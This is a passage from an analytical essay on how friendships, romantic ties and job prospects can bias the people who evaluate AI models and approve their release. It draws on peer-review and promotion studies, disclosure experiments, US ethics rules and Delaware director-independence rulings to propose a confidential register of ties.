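Rotating the evaluators would limit these friendships, and Krell points out that the staff assigned to large banks rotate. But the team loses knowledge each time an evaluator leaves. If a newcomer needs two months to learn the company's systems, an evaluator who stays for six months spends a third of her time learning, compared with a ninth for one who stays for eighteen. Replacing one or two people at a time would keep some experience in the team.

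METR could also have each report read by someone who has full access to the evidence but never works on site. That reader would catch a conclusion that was more favorable to the developer than the evidence justified. She would be less good at noticing what the team had failed to ask, because she would see only what they had collected.

METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. An engineer worried about a friend's project might not want to raise it with their shared manager. In a private interview, she could tell an evaluator in confidence, without going through anyone who has a stake in the project. This would work less well if the evaluator had also become friends with the manager.

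Job offers may be a stronger temptation than friendship. A company that works with six skilled evaluators for months will learn which ones it wants to hire, and an evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable. A waiting period before evaluators could take such a job would reduce that incentive. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career for people who can already earn more at a laboratory, so METR might have to pay them for the wait.

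### What counts as independent

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". What the pledge requires depends largely on the meaning of "independent". A company could sincerely call an evaluator independent even if the evaluator's head were married to one of the company's executives, as long as no money passed between the two organisations.

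Anthropic is more specific, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Including operational dependence is useful because it could cover an evaluator that needs a developer's free tokens for its other research, or a consultancy such as Accenture if much of its work came to depend on one developer's models. Read strictly, the criterion might even raise a question about METR's independence.

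The criteria do not mention family or past employment. Banning former employees would be a mistake, since it would exclude Barnes and many of the people best able to notice a weak test. A more sensible rule would depend on how recently someone left, whether they still own shares, and whether they would be assessing their own work or a close friend's. Under such a rule, someone who left OpenAI four years ago could assess its newest model, but not a safeguard they had designed.

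Family and romantic ties are simpler to remedy, because the assessing organization can usually send someone else. METR could ask each person it places in a laboratory whether they have a partner, relative, housemate or close friend there, and ask again every few months, since daily contact can create new ties. METR should keep the answers from the developer, which doesn't need to know about evaluators' private lives and could use the information as leverage. If METR kept someone with a close tie on the team because nobody else had her skills, its report could disclose the tie and say who had checked her conclusions, without naming the person she is close to.

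## What studies show about personal ties and disclosure

None of the cases so far shows whether a personal tie changed a safety decision, partly because AI companies make few such decisions and publish little about them. Committees that award research grants and professorships make thousands of decisions, and some keep records of who judged whom. Most of the evidence on how ties affect expert judgement therefore comes from universities.

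### Do experts favour people they know?

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Two researchers at Göteborg University wanted to know whether the council judged women fairly. The council refused to release its reviewers' scores, but an appeal court ruled that the scores were official documents, which Swedish law makes public.

Five reviewers had marked each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, the relevance of the proposal and its methods. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, compared the competence marks of applicants with similar publication records, controlling for sex, field, university and several other factors. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence than similar applicants without one. The council multiplied the three marks, so an extra 0.22 points would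 raise a typical applicant's final score by about 9%.

The researchers also expressed the bonus in publications, giving each paper points equal to its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other scientists cite the journal. An applicant without a tie needed an estimated 67 extra points to make up the difference, with a plausible range of 29 to 105. The average applicant had only 40 points in total.

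The bonus is surprising because the council didn't let reviewers score applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these members had raised their marks to help a colleague's associate. The members could have known about each tie because the council recorded it on its evaluation forms.

The evidence is limited because only about 14 of the applicants had a tie, and all of them applied to one council in one year. Applicants with ties had also published more on average. The bonus was in addition to the credit they received for their publications, but they may have been better in ways that publication counts don't measure.

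A follow-up study makes chance a less likely explanation. Sandström and Hällsten examined later applications for Swedish medical research grants in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008). They found that applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%, although women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men, a reversal of the earlier result.

The Swedish results suggest that recusal from scoring may not be enough. When Sam Altman left the vote on a Helion deal to his colleagues, they still knew that he owned part of the company. Someone who didn't know whose project it was would be a better judge, though few people inside an AI company could be kept from knowing.

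### The Spanish lottery

Comparing people with and without personal ties can't rule out that the two groups differ in ability. A well-known professor may attract better students, who then do well because they are good. Counting publications doesn't solve this problem, since committees also see things that publication lists leave out.

Spain's system for promoting academics happened to give researchers a way around the problem. From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a public university had to pass a national examination. Ministry officials chose the seven examiners by drawing numbered balls from a drum.

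Suppose two equally good candidates each have a former thesis adviser in the pool, and the lottery puts only one of the advisers on the committee. Any later difference in the candidates' chances must come from the adviser's presence. Real candidates differ in ability, but the lottery is random, so over many draws the candidates whose advisers are chosen are as good on average as those whose advisers are not.

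Well-connected candidates are more likely to have a connection on the committee, so Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, also had to allow for the number of ties each candidate could expect. If every professor in the pool has a 10% chance of selection, a candidate with two co-authors in it can expect 0.2 of them on the committee. A candidate who gets one co-author has 0.8 more than expected, and one who gets none has 0.2 fewer. The economists measured how these differences, which arose by chance, affected the results of 967 examinations with nearly 32,000 applications.

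About 11% of applications succeeded. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of success by 9 percentage points, or 78% of the average success rate. Having a colleague from the same university on it raised the chance by 4 points, and a weaker tie, such as a professor who had sat on the candidate's thesis panel, raised it by 2 points. Merely sharing a co-author or adviser with a committee member made no detectable difference.

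Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate slightly more than being well above average (by one standard deviation) on publications, citations, students supervised and thesis panels all at once, which added about 7 points.

Spanish law required examiners to withdraw if they had a close personal connection to a candidate, but relied on them to report the connection themselves. Of 832 professors assigned by lottery to judge their own former doctoral students, 22 withdrew. Examiners with no former doctoral student among the candidates withdrew about as often.

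Several of the detailed results bear on AI safety, where many experts know one another and few tests have agreed pass marks:

- In small disciplines, candidates had more ties to examiners, and close ties helped them more.
- Examiners with strong research records favoured people they knew about as much as weaker researchers did. Eminence was no protection against bias.
- In law, where publications in the main international journals had little effect on promotion, direct ties helped about twice as much as in the average discipline. Law may differ in other ways, but this fits the idea that personal ties matter more when there is less measurable evidence.

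### Favouritism or inside knowledge?

The lottery separates the effect of a tie from the candidate's merit, but it doesn't show why the tie helped. An examiner may favour a former student out of loyalty, or may know that the student did most of the work on a joint paper.

Zinovyeva and Bagues tested these explanations by looking at what the successful candidates published over the next five years. If examiners had used inside knowledge to spot talent, the people they promoted should have done well. Candidates promoted with a slight acquaintance on the committee published more than other successful candidates, especially at the associate level. But those promoted with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records before and after promotion.

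In the published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) concluded that bias outweighs any gain in information when the examiner is an adviser, colleague or co-author. They accepted that close colleagues might know about other valuable qualities, such as a willingness to help, but doubted that this could explain such a large advantage.

Judging examiners by later publications also has a weakness, because a promotion may itself change how much someone publishes. The effect may differ for well-connected people, who might get more administrative work or better collaborators. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, therefore used the same Spanish data but ignored everything after the examination.

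Their method relies on the fact that inside knowledge can help or hurt a candidate, whereas favours only help. A friend may know that a candidate with a thin record has nearly finished a brilliant paper, or that a candidate with a long record relied on her co-authors.

In a simplified version of their model, the chance of promotion is

Φ((*x* + *B*) ÷ *σ*),

where *x* is how far the candidate's visible record stands above the pass mark, *B* is the size of the favour, and *σ* is 1 for a stranger and larger when the examiner has private information. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. The table gives the chances for invented values: *B* = 0.5 for a favour, *σ* = 1.5 for private information, and records one unit below the pass mark, level with it and one unit above it.

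| Examiner | Weak record | Borderline record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Friend with private information, no favours | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Friend who does favours, no private information | 31% | 69% | 93% |

If friends only supply information, a candidate who looks strong does worse when judged by a friend than by a stranger, because she has more to lose from what the friend knows. If friends only do favours, all candidates do better when judged by a friend.

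Bramoullé and Huremović found that personal ties brought both information and favours. At the associate level, where examiners knew less about the candidates, slight acquaintances supplied information and no detectable favours. Close contacts also supplied information, but their favours had a larger effect than the information did. At the full professor level, they detected favours from both groups but no useful information. These results depend on assumptions about the shape of the distributions and how favours vary between candidates, but they broadly agree with the evidence from later publications.

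Candidates seem to understand that being known to an examiner can hurt them. In *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015) found that researchers were less likely to apply when a lottery had put a colleague or co-author on an Italian evaluation committee. Most of those who held back had weak research records. Yet across 300,000 evaluation reports, examiners judged people they knew more favourably. Some of those higher ratings may be deserved, because the weak candidates who expected an examiner to recognise their weaknesses had already dropped out.

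An AI company could apply the same reasoning to a reviewer who has friends on several teams. If she sometimes fails a friend's model that looks good on paper, she is probably using what she knows about the friend. But if she judges every model her friends build more leniently than reviewers who don't know them, the company should suspect favouritism.

### What it would cost to exclude everyone with a tie

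The Spanish results support barring advisers from judging their own students. But a rule that excluded everyone with any tie would also remove the acquaintances who chose well, and in a narrow field it might leave the decision to people who don't understand the work.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured this trade-off at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, which suggests that they worked on similar problems. To estimate the effect of closeness, she compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, and the applicants cited by each group were of similar quality.

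Reviewers favoured work in their own area, but they were also better at judging its quality. Li measured a project's quality by how often other scientists later cited the resulting research, including research by applicants who were denied the grant. Committees with close reviewers were more likely to fund projects that later earned many citations. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

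That is a fairly small loss, and Li writes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" outweigh the harms of bias. A funder might reasonably give up 3% of quality to be fairer to newcomers. Li also warns that some students may be put off entering a field that looks like a club, an effect that the citation counts of existing applicants can't measure.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to their own. Experts can see more faults, and may hold their own specialty to a higher standard. The NIH reviewers may have favoured their own fields because they wanted those fields to get more money, or because they knew whose work they were reading.

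An example with invented numbers shows when a biased expert is still worth having. Suppose three people estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm. A common measure of error squares the bias, squares the typical random error, and adds the two. A stranger to the project has no bias, but her estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points, so she scores 9. A former colleague of the project leader knows the system better and has a random error of only 1 point, but tends to estimate 2 points too low. He scores

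2² + 1² = 5,

which is better than the stranger. The leader's husband is equally expert and estimates 4 points too low. He scores 4² + 1² = 17, much worse than the stranger. With these numbers, a company should exclude the husband and keep the colleague, and a rule that treated all ties alike would get one of them wrong.

The company could also have the former colleague brief the stranger, who would then make the estimate. Sharing facts, such as how a test works, is less risky than sharing opinions about whether a result looks worrying.

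Li's study supports using evaluators who have worked on similar models, and perhaps former employees of a laboratory. It offers little evidence about spouses or close friends, because citing someone's paper is very different from having a close personal relationship with them. The Spanish results on advisers and co-authors are a better guide to those relationships, though they too concern professional ties.

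### Directors who are independent on paper

Company directors, unlike grant reviewers, hire, pay and if necessary dismiss the chief executive, who may have helped choose them. The usual definition of an independent director covers only financial and family ties.

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties to this definition. They studied about a hundred of the largest American companies and checked what each director had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region or an acquaintance. They counted a pair as socially tied if the two shared at least two of these.

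Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Boards that met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to the company's results, and were more likely to replace a chief executive when results were poor.

The last finding is the most relevant to safety, since a board that is unwilling to dismiss a chief executive has little power over one who ignores its warnings. But the directors were not randomly assigned, so the social ties may not be the cause. A powerful chief executive may be able both to fill a board with like-minded people and to obtain high pay, in which case the ties would be a result of that power. The measure of social ties is also crude. It could treat two people as connected because they attended the same university, even if they never met, and treat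 old friends from different regions and professions as strangers.

A company can also do a director a favour without making her richer. In *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence*, Cai, Xu and Yang (2016) studied companies that gave money to charities linked to their independent directors, and found that chief executives earned more at these companies. Companies with weaker governance were more likely to make such gifts, so the gifts may not have caused the higher pay. The finding is still relevant to AI companies, which often recruit directors and trustees from universities and non-profits. One of Anthropic's trustees, for instance, could have no financial stake in the company and still care a great deal about an institute that needs money.

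### The coin-jar experiment

If an organisation can't remove a tie, it can at least disclose it. People who know about the tie can discount the advice they receive, and the adviser may be more careful knowing that they are on guard. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used several jars of coins to test both expectations with 147 students.

Some students, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each jar after seeing the jar only briefly and from a distance. They earned more the closer they came to the true amount. The other students were advisers, who could examine the jar up close and then suggested a figure to an estimator.

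The experimenters varied the advisers' pay and what the estimators knew about it. In one group, the adviser earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, so their interests were the same. In the second, the adviser earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator didn't know about this conflict of interest. The third group had the same conflict, but the estimator learned about it, and the adviser knew that.

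| Group | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | About $16 | About $14 |
| Hidden conflict | About $20 | About $17 |
| Disclosed conflict | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $4 more than advisers without one. Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse, raising the suggestions by roughly another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, guessing about $6 below the suggested figure, compared with $3 when the conflict was hidden. But this extra $3 discount didn't offset the $4 increase. Advisers earned the most and estimators the least when the conflict was disclosed.

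Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that exaggeration is fair once the estimator has been warned. Estimators had difficulty correcting for the bias because they knew which way the advice leaned but not how far, and because a suggested number is hard to ignore.

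A director who learns that a safety reviewer is married to the head of the project is in much the same position. Suppose the reviewer puts the risk of serious harm at 3%. The director can guess that the true figure is higher, but she can't tell from the disclosure whether to use 4% or 10%. To work that out, she would have to see the evidence or ask someone else for an estimate.

The experiment was deliberately simple. Strangers played for small sums, the advisers had no reputation to protect, and the people they advised had no second adviser to consult. The conflict was purely financial, and the advisers could not avoid it. A safety reviewer who expects to work with the same directors for years has more reason to be careful than those advisers did, because the directors may eventually find out if she was wrong.

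### Why advice can become harder to refuse

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied this in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In a typical experiment, people chose between two gambles, and an adviser who stood to gain from the worse gamble recommended it. When the adviser disclosed this interest, people trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it.

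Refusing advice is normally easy, since two people can disagree. After an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, a refusal may look like an accusation of dishonesty. Some people would rather take bad advice than seem to make that accusation. Others feel they should help the adviser, now that they know what he wants.

This could easily happen on a board. A chief executive who discloses that he owns part of a company has behaved properly, but he has also made it more awkward for a colleague to vote against a deal with that company. The awkwardness doesn't always overcome a colleague's doubts. Shivon Zilis knew about Altman's stake in Helion and was still uneasy about the proposed deal.

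The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when the adviser didn't know that the listener had learned of it, when the listener could change her mind later, or when she could decide in private. An AI company could meet most of these conditions with little effort. A lawyer could tell the directors about a colleague's interest, the colleague could leave before the discussion, and the directors could vote in writing and confirm the result a few days later. Confirming the vote later would be less useful for a release, which may be hard to undo.

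### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it, so that they could tell the people they advised that they had no conflict. A duty to disclose might also persuade an executive not to invest in a supplier. It wouldn't change whom an executive is married to, but it might persuade them not to review their spouse's work.

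The effect of disclosure also depends on the adviser's profession. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first, seemingly because mentioning the conflict reminded them of their duty. Where the norm is weaker, disclosure may feel more like permission to pursue their own interest. AI safety is a young profession with no licensing body and no long tradition of putting the client first, so a company can't assume that its reviewers will respond as a conscientious doctor would.

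Disclosure also lets a board choose a different reviewer when it learns of a conflict, so the decision doesn't depend on how well people correct for biased advice. The coin-jar experiment didn't test this use, because the estimators could only adjust their guesses.

### How far the findings carry over to AI releases

The Spanish study is probably the closest of these to a release decision. Experts with wide discretion judged the work of people they knew, in a system that relied on them to declare their own ties, and close ties had a large effect. A reviewer deciding whether a model is safe enough has at least as much discretion, but she usually has a lot of test data. Unlike an examiner who promotes a mediocre professor, she could also damage her career or hurt people with a bad decision. Fear of blame might make her stricter with everyone, including her friends.

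Research on computer science conferences is closer to AI in subject but less directly about personal ties. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had each paper at a conference on web search and data mining reviewed by two people who could see its authors' names and two who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more favourable to famous authors and to authors from leading universities and companies. Hiding the names helps with this kind of bias, but a company's reviewers will nearly always know which team built the model they are reviewing.

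The studies also cover only some of the ways a tie can affect safety. Grant scores and promotions are evidence about judgement, but they provide little evidence about whether a friend will delay a warning or a supervisor will check a friend's work less closely.

Researchers can't simply repeat the Spanish study with AI releases, because there are too few releases. If reviewers without a tie approved 80% of models and reviewers with one approved 90%, detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 decisions from each group. Few companies will make that many major release decisions before their staff, tests and rules have changed completely. Releases also have no agreed measure of success comparable to later citations. A dangerous model may cause no harm because nobody misuses it, and if a company holds a model back, nobody finds out whether releasing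 it would have been safe.

Companies make many smaller safety judgements, such as how to classify an incident, whether a failed trial counts as a failure and whether a fix is good enough. A company could choose reviewers for these at random from a pool of qualified people, after excluding spouses and others with an obvious conflict. If it also kept a confidential list of friendships and past working relationships, an outside evaluator could compare the verdicts of reviewers with and without such ties. A second reviewer who didn't know the first one's verdict could reassess a sample of the cases, which would help show whether the friends had been lenient or well informed. The company would learn something from this within a year or two, without waiting for a disputed release.

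## Which relationships the existing rules cover

Before a company can keep reviewers with a conflict of interest away from a release, it has to decide which relationships count. Funders, governments, conferences and courts have each decided this differently for their own purposes.

In a hypothetical case, Leila heads safety testing at a privately owned AI company. Owen leads the release of the model her team is testing, and he earns a bonus if it comes out on time. They have lived together for two years, but they aren't married and have no children. Most people would want someone else to decide whether Owen's model passes. Whether any rule requires that depends on who pays for the work and what position Leila holds.

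### Publicly funded research

Suppose the company takes a research contract from the US Public Health Service (PHS), the group of federal agencies that includes the NIH, to study how well the model diagnoses disease. If Leila helps run the study, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011) applies to her. It covers everyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, whatever their title.

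Investigators must disclose their significant financial interests, and those of a spouse or dependent children, if these reasonably appear related to their work. For a listed company, an interest is significant if the past year's pay and the current value of any shares together exceed $5,000. For a private company, it is significant if the pay exceeds $5,000 or the family holds any shares. These thresholds were in force in August 2026, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sets the same ones for PHS grants.

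Owen isn't Leila's husband, so his shares and bonus don't count under the rule. Even if they were married, the relationship itself wouldn't count, because the rule covers only money. If they married, Leila would have 30 days from the wedding to report any significant financial interest she acquired through it.

The rule exempts an investigator's salary and shares in her own company, but the exemption doesn't mention her spouse's. If Leila and Owen married, that wording would require her to disclose his shares in the company but not her own, even though hers give her at least as much reason to want the model to succeed.

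Institutions may set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and must then follow them. The University of New Hampshire's *Significant financial interests*, for instance, adds domestic partners to the list, so Owen's shares would count there.

When an interest counts, an official at the institution decides whether it could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, the official writes a management plan, which may include public disclosure, an independent monitor, a change of staff or the sale of shares. The plan may also include "severance of relationships that create financial conflicts", which presumably means business relationships.

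The rule is most useful when someone discloses an interest late. If the interest turns out to be a conflict, the institution has 120 days to go back over the research and determine whether it was biased. It must record which documents it examined, who sat on the review panel and what the panel concluded. OpenAI's board could have reviewed Shivon Zilis's earlier votes in this way when it learned about her children in 2022.

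### Government officials

Suppose Leila is instead a career official at a federal agency that tests AI models, while Owen still works for the company. *Personal and business relationships* (2025), the impartiality rule for executive branch staff in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers anyone in her household, so it makes no difference that they aren't married. If Owen presents the model to the agency, he represents a party to the matter. Even if he doesn't, Leila must consider his bonus, because the rule also covers the financial interests of people officials live with.

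That second route covers only household members, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Employee's Obligation under 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502(a)* (1994). If Leila had a brother who lived elsewhere and owned shares in the company, his shares alone wouldn't oblige her to consider whether to step aside.

Leila has to judge whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. If so, she must stay out of the matter unless an official with authority over ethics questions lets her take part. That official can also raise the issue without waiting for her.

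One of the rule's examples resembles Leila's case. A Defense Department employee leads the office testing a new jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend heads the manufacturer's aviation division and is promoting the engine. Friends aren't on the rule's list of covered relationships, but a catch-all clause lets officials use the same process for other ties. The employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would doubt the employee's impartiality. Leila's case is easier to judge because she lives with the man promoting the product.

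The official who decides whether to let an employee take part in a matter may consider the nature of the relationship, the money at stake, how much discretion she has, how sensitive the matter is and how hard she would be to replace. The rule explicitly excludes her reputation for honesty. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, kept Zilis on the board because they trusted her to control her own conflict.

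The rule applies only to matters involving specific parties, which leaves a significant gap. In another of its examples, a Labor Department employee may help draft safety legislation for nearly all employers even though the employee's spouse works for one of them. Leila could likewise draft standards for the whole AI industry. This exception makes sense for a law affecting millions of firms, but a standard for the most powerful models might affect only five or six companies, including Owen's.

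### Conference reviewers

Suppose instead that Owen submits a paper about his model to a machine-learning conference where Leila is a reviewer. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest such conferences, treats a "family or close personal relationship" as a conflict. It also counts doctoral advisers and their students, and anyone who has co-written a research article with the reviewer in the past three years. ICML (2026), another large conference, uses almost the same definition but adds other frequent or recent collaborators.

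Leila and Owen would also have a conflict at either conference because they share an employer. Reviewers list where they have worked, and the system hides papers from anyone whose recent workplace matches an author's. Leila would therefore never receive Owen's paper, even if they had told nobody about their relationship.

Reviewers declare personal ties in an online profile, which other people can normally see. For an unusual tie that falls outside the definition but would still make a review unfair, they can make the entry visible only to the conference's program chairs. If the chairs doubt that the conflict is real, they can have someone else investigate it confidentially. Under this wording, a couple who live together would have a weaker claim to privacy than two people with a more unusual tie, which seems backwards.

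NeurIPS counts an agreement to inflate a rating out of "personal loyalties" as collusion. A reviewer who hides a tie to help someone therefore risks penalties that include removal from the reviewing system, not just from the paper.

Strict rules are practical for conferences because they have thousands of reviewers and lose little by reassigning a paper. A company might have only two or three people who could do Leila's job.

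### Company directors

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have no fixed list of relationships that disqualify a director. They judge independence from the facts of each case. If Leila were on the company's board and shareholders claimed that Owen hid a dangerous test result and that the company should sue him, a court might have to decide whether she could consider that claim impartially.

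Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, ruled on a similar problem at the software company Oracle. Shareholders had accused four directors of insider trading, and Oracle asked two other directors to investigate. After their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, the two directors advised Oracle in a 1,110-page report not to pursue the claims.

Both investigators were professors at Stanford University. One of the accused was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the investigators, and another had a conference centre named after him at a Stanford institute. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had discussed funding a proposed $170 million scholarship programme there. The investigators had tenure, so none of these people could take away their jobs. Their report left out many of the ties, which became known only when the shareholders' lawyers obtained evidence.

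Strine let the case continue because the investigators hadn't proved they were independent. He imagined two rich brothers on the same board, neither of whom needed the other's money, and thought no sensible person would let one investigate the other. He wrote that judges should consider love, friendship and collegiality as well as greed. By that reasoning, Leila plainly couldn't investigate Owen.

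The following year, in *Beam v. Stewart* (Veasey, 2004), the Delaware Supreme Court made it hard for shareholders to use friendship as grounds for doubting directors' impartiality. A shareholder had tried to sue the businesswoman Martha Stewart on behalf of Stewart's company. Shareholders have to ask the board to bring such a case unless there is reasonable doubt that a majority of directors could decide impartially. The shareholder argued that directors were too friendly with Stewart, noting that one had attended the same wedding reception as her and that a magazine had written about their close friendship.

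The court didn't think that was enough. A friendship raises a reasonable doubt about a director's independence only if she would sooner risk her reputation than the relationship. Family ties can meet that test, and so can a "particularly close or intimate" personal relationship.

The two rulings differ partly because the burden of proof differed. Oracle's investigators had to prove their independence, and the shareholders could demand evidence about it. Stewart's fellow directors were presumed independent, and the shareholder had to rebut that with specific facts at the start of the case. Leila's home life would probably be enough under either ruling, but under the Stewart ruling a shareholder would have to know about it before suing.

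Courts later gave more weight to evidence of friendship. In *Sanchez* (2015), the court distinguished a longstanding personal relationship from a "thin social-circle friendship", according to The Race to the Bottom's *Director Independence and Reversing Beam v. Stewart (Part 2)*. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director of the games company Zynga and her husband co-owned a private aeroplane with the company's former chief executive and controlling shareholder. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling in Zynga* (2016) reports that the shared plane alone was enough to raise a reasonable doubt about the director's independence.

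The court reasoned that sharing a plane takes so much planning that it suggests a "continuing, close personal friendship", as LexBlog quotes the ruling. Sharing a home takes much more planning. Davis Polk's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Relationships Taint Director Independence, Promotes Internet Searches* notes that the judges also said shareholders could discover such ties by searching the internet. However, a search would miss a couple who had kept their relationship quiet.

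Delaware's legislature then gave directors more protection with SB 21, adopted in March 2025, which rewrote section 144 of the Delaware Code, on deals between a company and its insiders. A director now counts as disinterested only if she has no "material relationship" with a person who has a material interest in the deal. The relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other", but it is material only if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. If Owen was an officer of the company and sold it a start-up, Leila's vote for the purchase shouldn't count towards the required majority of disinterested directors.

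At listed companies, however, the law now presumes that a director is disinterested if she isn't a party to the deal and the board has found that she meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome the presumption. Before the change, judges decided the question using their own earlier rulings, as Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the main provisions in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

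Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains that complying with SB 21 can shield an executive who proposes and negotiates a deal in which he has an interest. The executive must tell the board or a committee the material facts, including his part in starting the deal, and a majority of the disinterested directors must approve it. A company that follows the law therefore has little legal reason to make an interested executive recuse himself from the early stages, where he may have the most influence. Sam Altman had such an interest when he proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion.

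### The same couple under each rule

| Rule | Does the tie count? | Who must know? | What follows? | Does it cover Leila's real job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHS-funded research | No. If they married, Owen's finances could count | An official at the institution | Nothing now. After a wedding, possibly a management plan | Only if the PHS funds the work |
| Federal impartiality rule | Yes, because they share a household | The ethics official, if Leila wants permission to take part | Recusal, unless the official authorises her to stay | No |
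| NeurIPS and ICML | Yes, as a close personal relationship and through their shared employer | The conference, through her profile | Someone else reviews the paper | No |
| Delaware rulings on independence | Very probably | The court, usually because a shareholder has found out | Leila counts as unable to judge a claim against Owen | Only if she is a director |
| Delaware section 144, after SB 21 | Probably | The board or committee that approves the deal | Her vote doesn't count towards the disinterested majority | Only if she is a director |

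Leila is an employee who tests a private company's product with the company's own money, so she may fall outside all five rows. The disclosure duties of listed companies wouldn't apply either unless she or Owen were a director or executive officer. She may be free to approve the model even though her field's main conferences wouldn't let her review Owen's paper about it.

That leaves the company's own code of conduct, which can cover personal ties if the company chooses. The company can also make exceptions for people it doesn't want to lose. Outsiders can't always tell what it has chosen. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in 2024 without disclosing the details.

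Governments could close part of the gap by attaching conditions to money, as the PHS already does. A private company that wants a PHS research contract has to adopt a conflict policy and publish it. A government department that buys access to AI models could require its suppliers to do the same, with a policy that also covers personal ties. This wouldn't affect a developer that didn't sell to the government, but the largest developers would have to think hard before giving up such a customer.

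### Who a better rule would cover

These systems already contain most of the parts of a workable rule. The PHS definition is a good basis for deciding whom to cover, because it depends on what people do rather than their titles. For AI, the rule should cover anyone who chooses, runs or interprets safety tests, classifies incidents, or recommends or approves a release. It should also cover the chief executive and any director who oversees safety.

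A company unsure whether a job belongs on the list could check whether the person doing it can change what the next person in the chain sees. The list would then include a junior engineer who decides which failed trials to report, but not a senior sales manager who only receives the final decision. This test would keep the company out of most employees' private lives.

The ties should include partners, close relatives, household members, recent mentors and close collaborators. Three years is a sensible limit for professional ties, and researchers already know it from the conferences. Former partners should also be included for a time, because a bad break-up can make a reviewer too harsh.

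Friendship is harder to define because people disagree about what makes a friend close. The aeroplane case suggests using facts that someone could check. Two colleagues might have to register if they own property together, have lent each other a significant sum, regularly go on holiday together or have lived together in the past few years. Some close friends do none of these things, so the rule also needs a catch-all like the one in the jet-engine example.

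The company should make a safety reviewer prove her impartiality, as the Oracle ruling required of the two professors. Like them, she has the power to clear her colleagues, and outsiders have little chance to check her reasons. If there is real doubt about whether she can judge a model impartially, someone else should do it.

The rule would also have to cover general policy more strictly than the government's rule does. A company might be preparing only one major model when it revises its threshold for dangerous behaviour. If that model is Owen's and Leila helps set the new threshold, she is deciding whether his model passes, even though the policy never mentions it. She should stay out of any general decision that would determine whether a pending model is released.

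### A confidential register

People won't report a relationship to a manager who might gossip about it or hold it against them. Someone outside the management line, such as an outside lawyer who answers to an independent director, should therefore keep the register. It would list the two names, the general kind of tie and the date. It wouldn't need to record whether two people were lovers or cousins, since "close personal tie" is enough to decide who should step aside.

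Managers would receive only the resulting instruction, for example that Leila will not take part in testing a certain model. NeurIPS and ICML already offer a version of this for unusual conflicts, which only the program chairs can see. If the chief executive had the tie, the independent director would choose the remedy. This would address the weakness in Open Philanthropy's policy, which lets the leadership help decide.

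Privacy is the most serious objection to a register. Some people would be disclosing their sexuality, an affair or a relationship they had hidden from their family. A leak could also give a competitor or a foreign intelligence service material for blackmail. Keeping entries short and deleting them once a tie has ended and any waiting period has passed reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A company that can't keep the register secure shouldn't have one. It could instead ask people to step aside without giving a reason, though it would know less.

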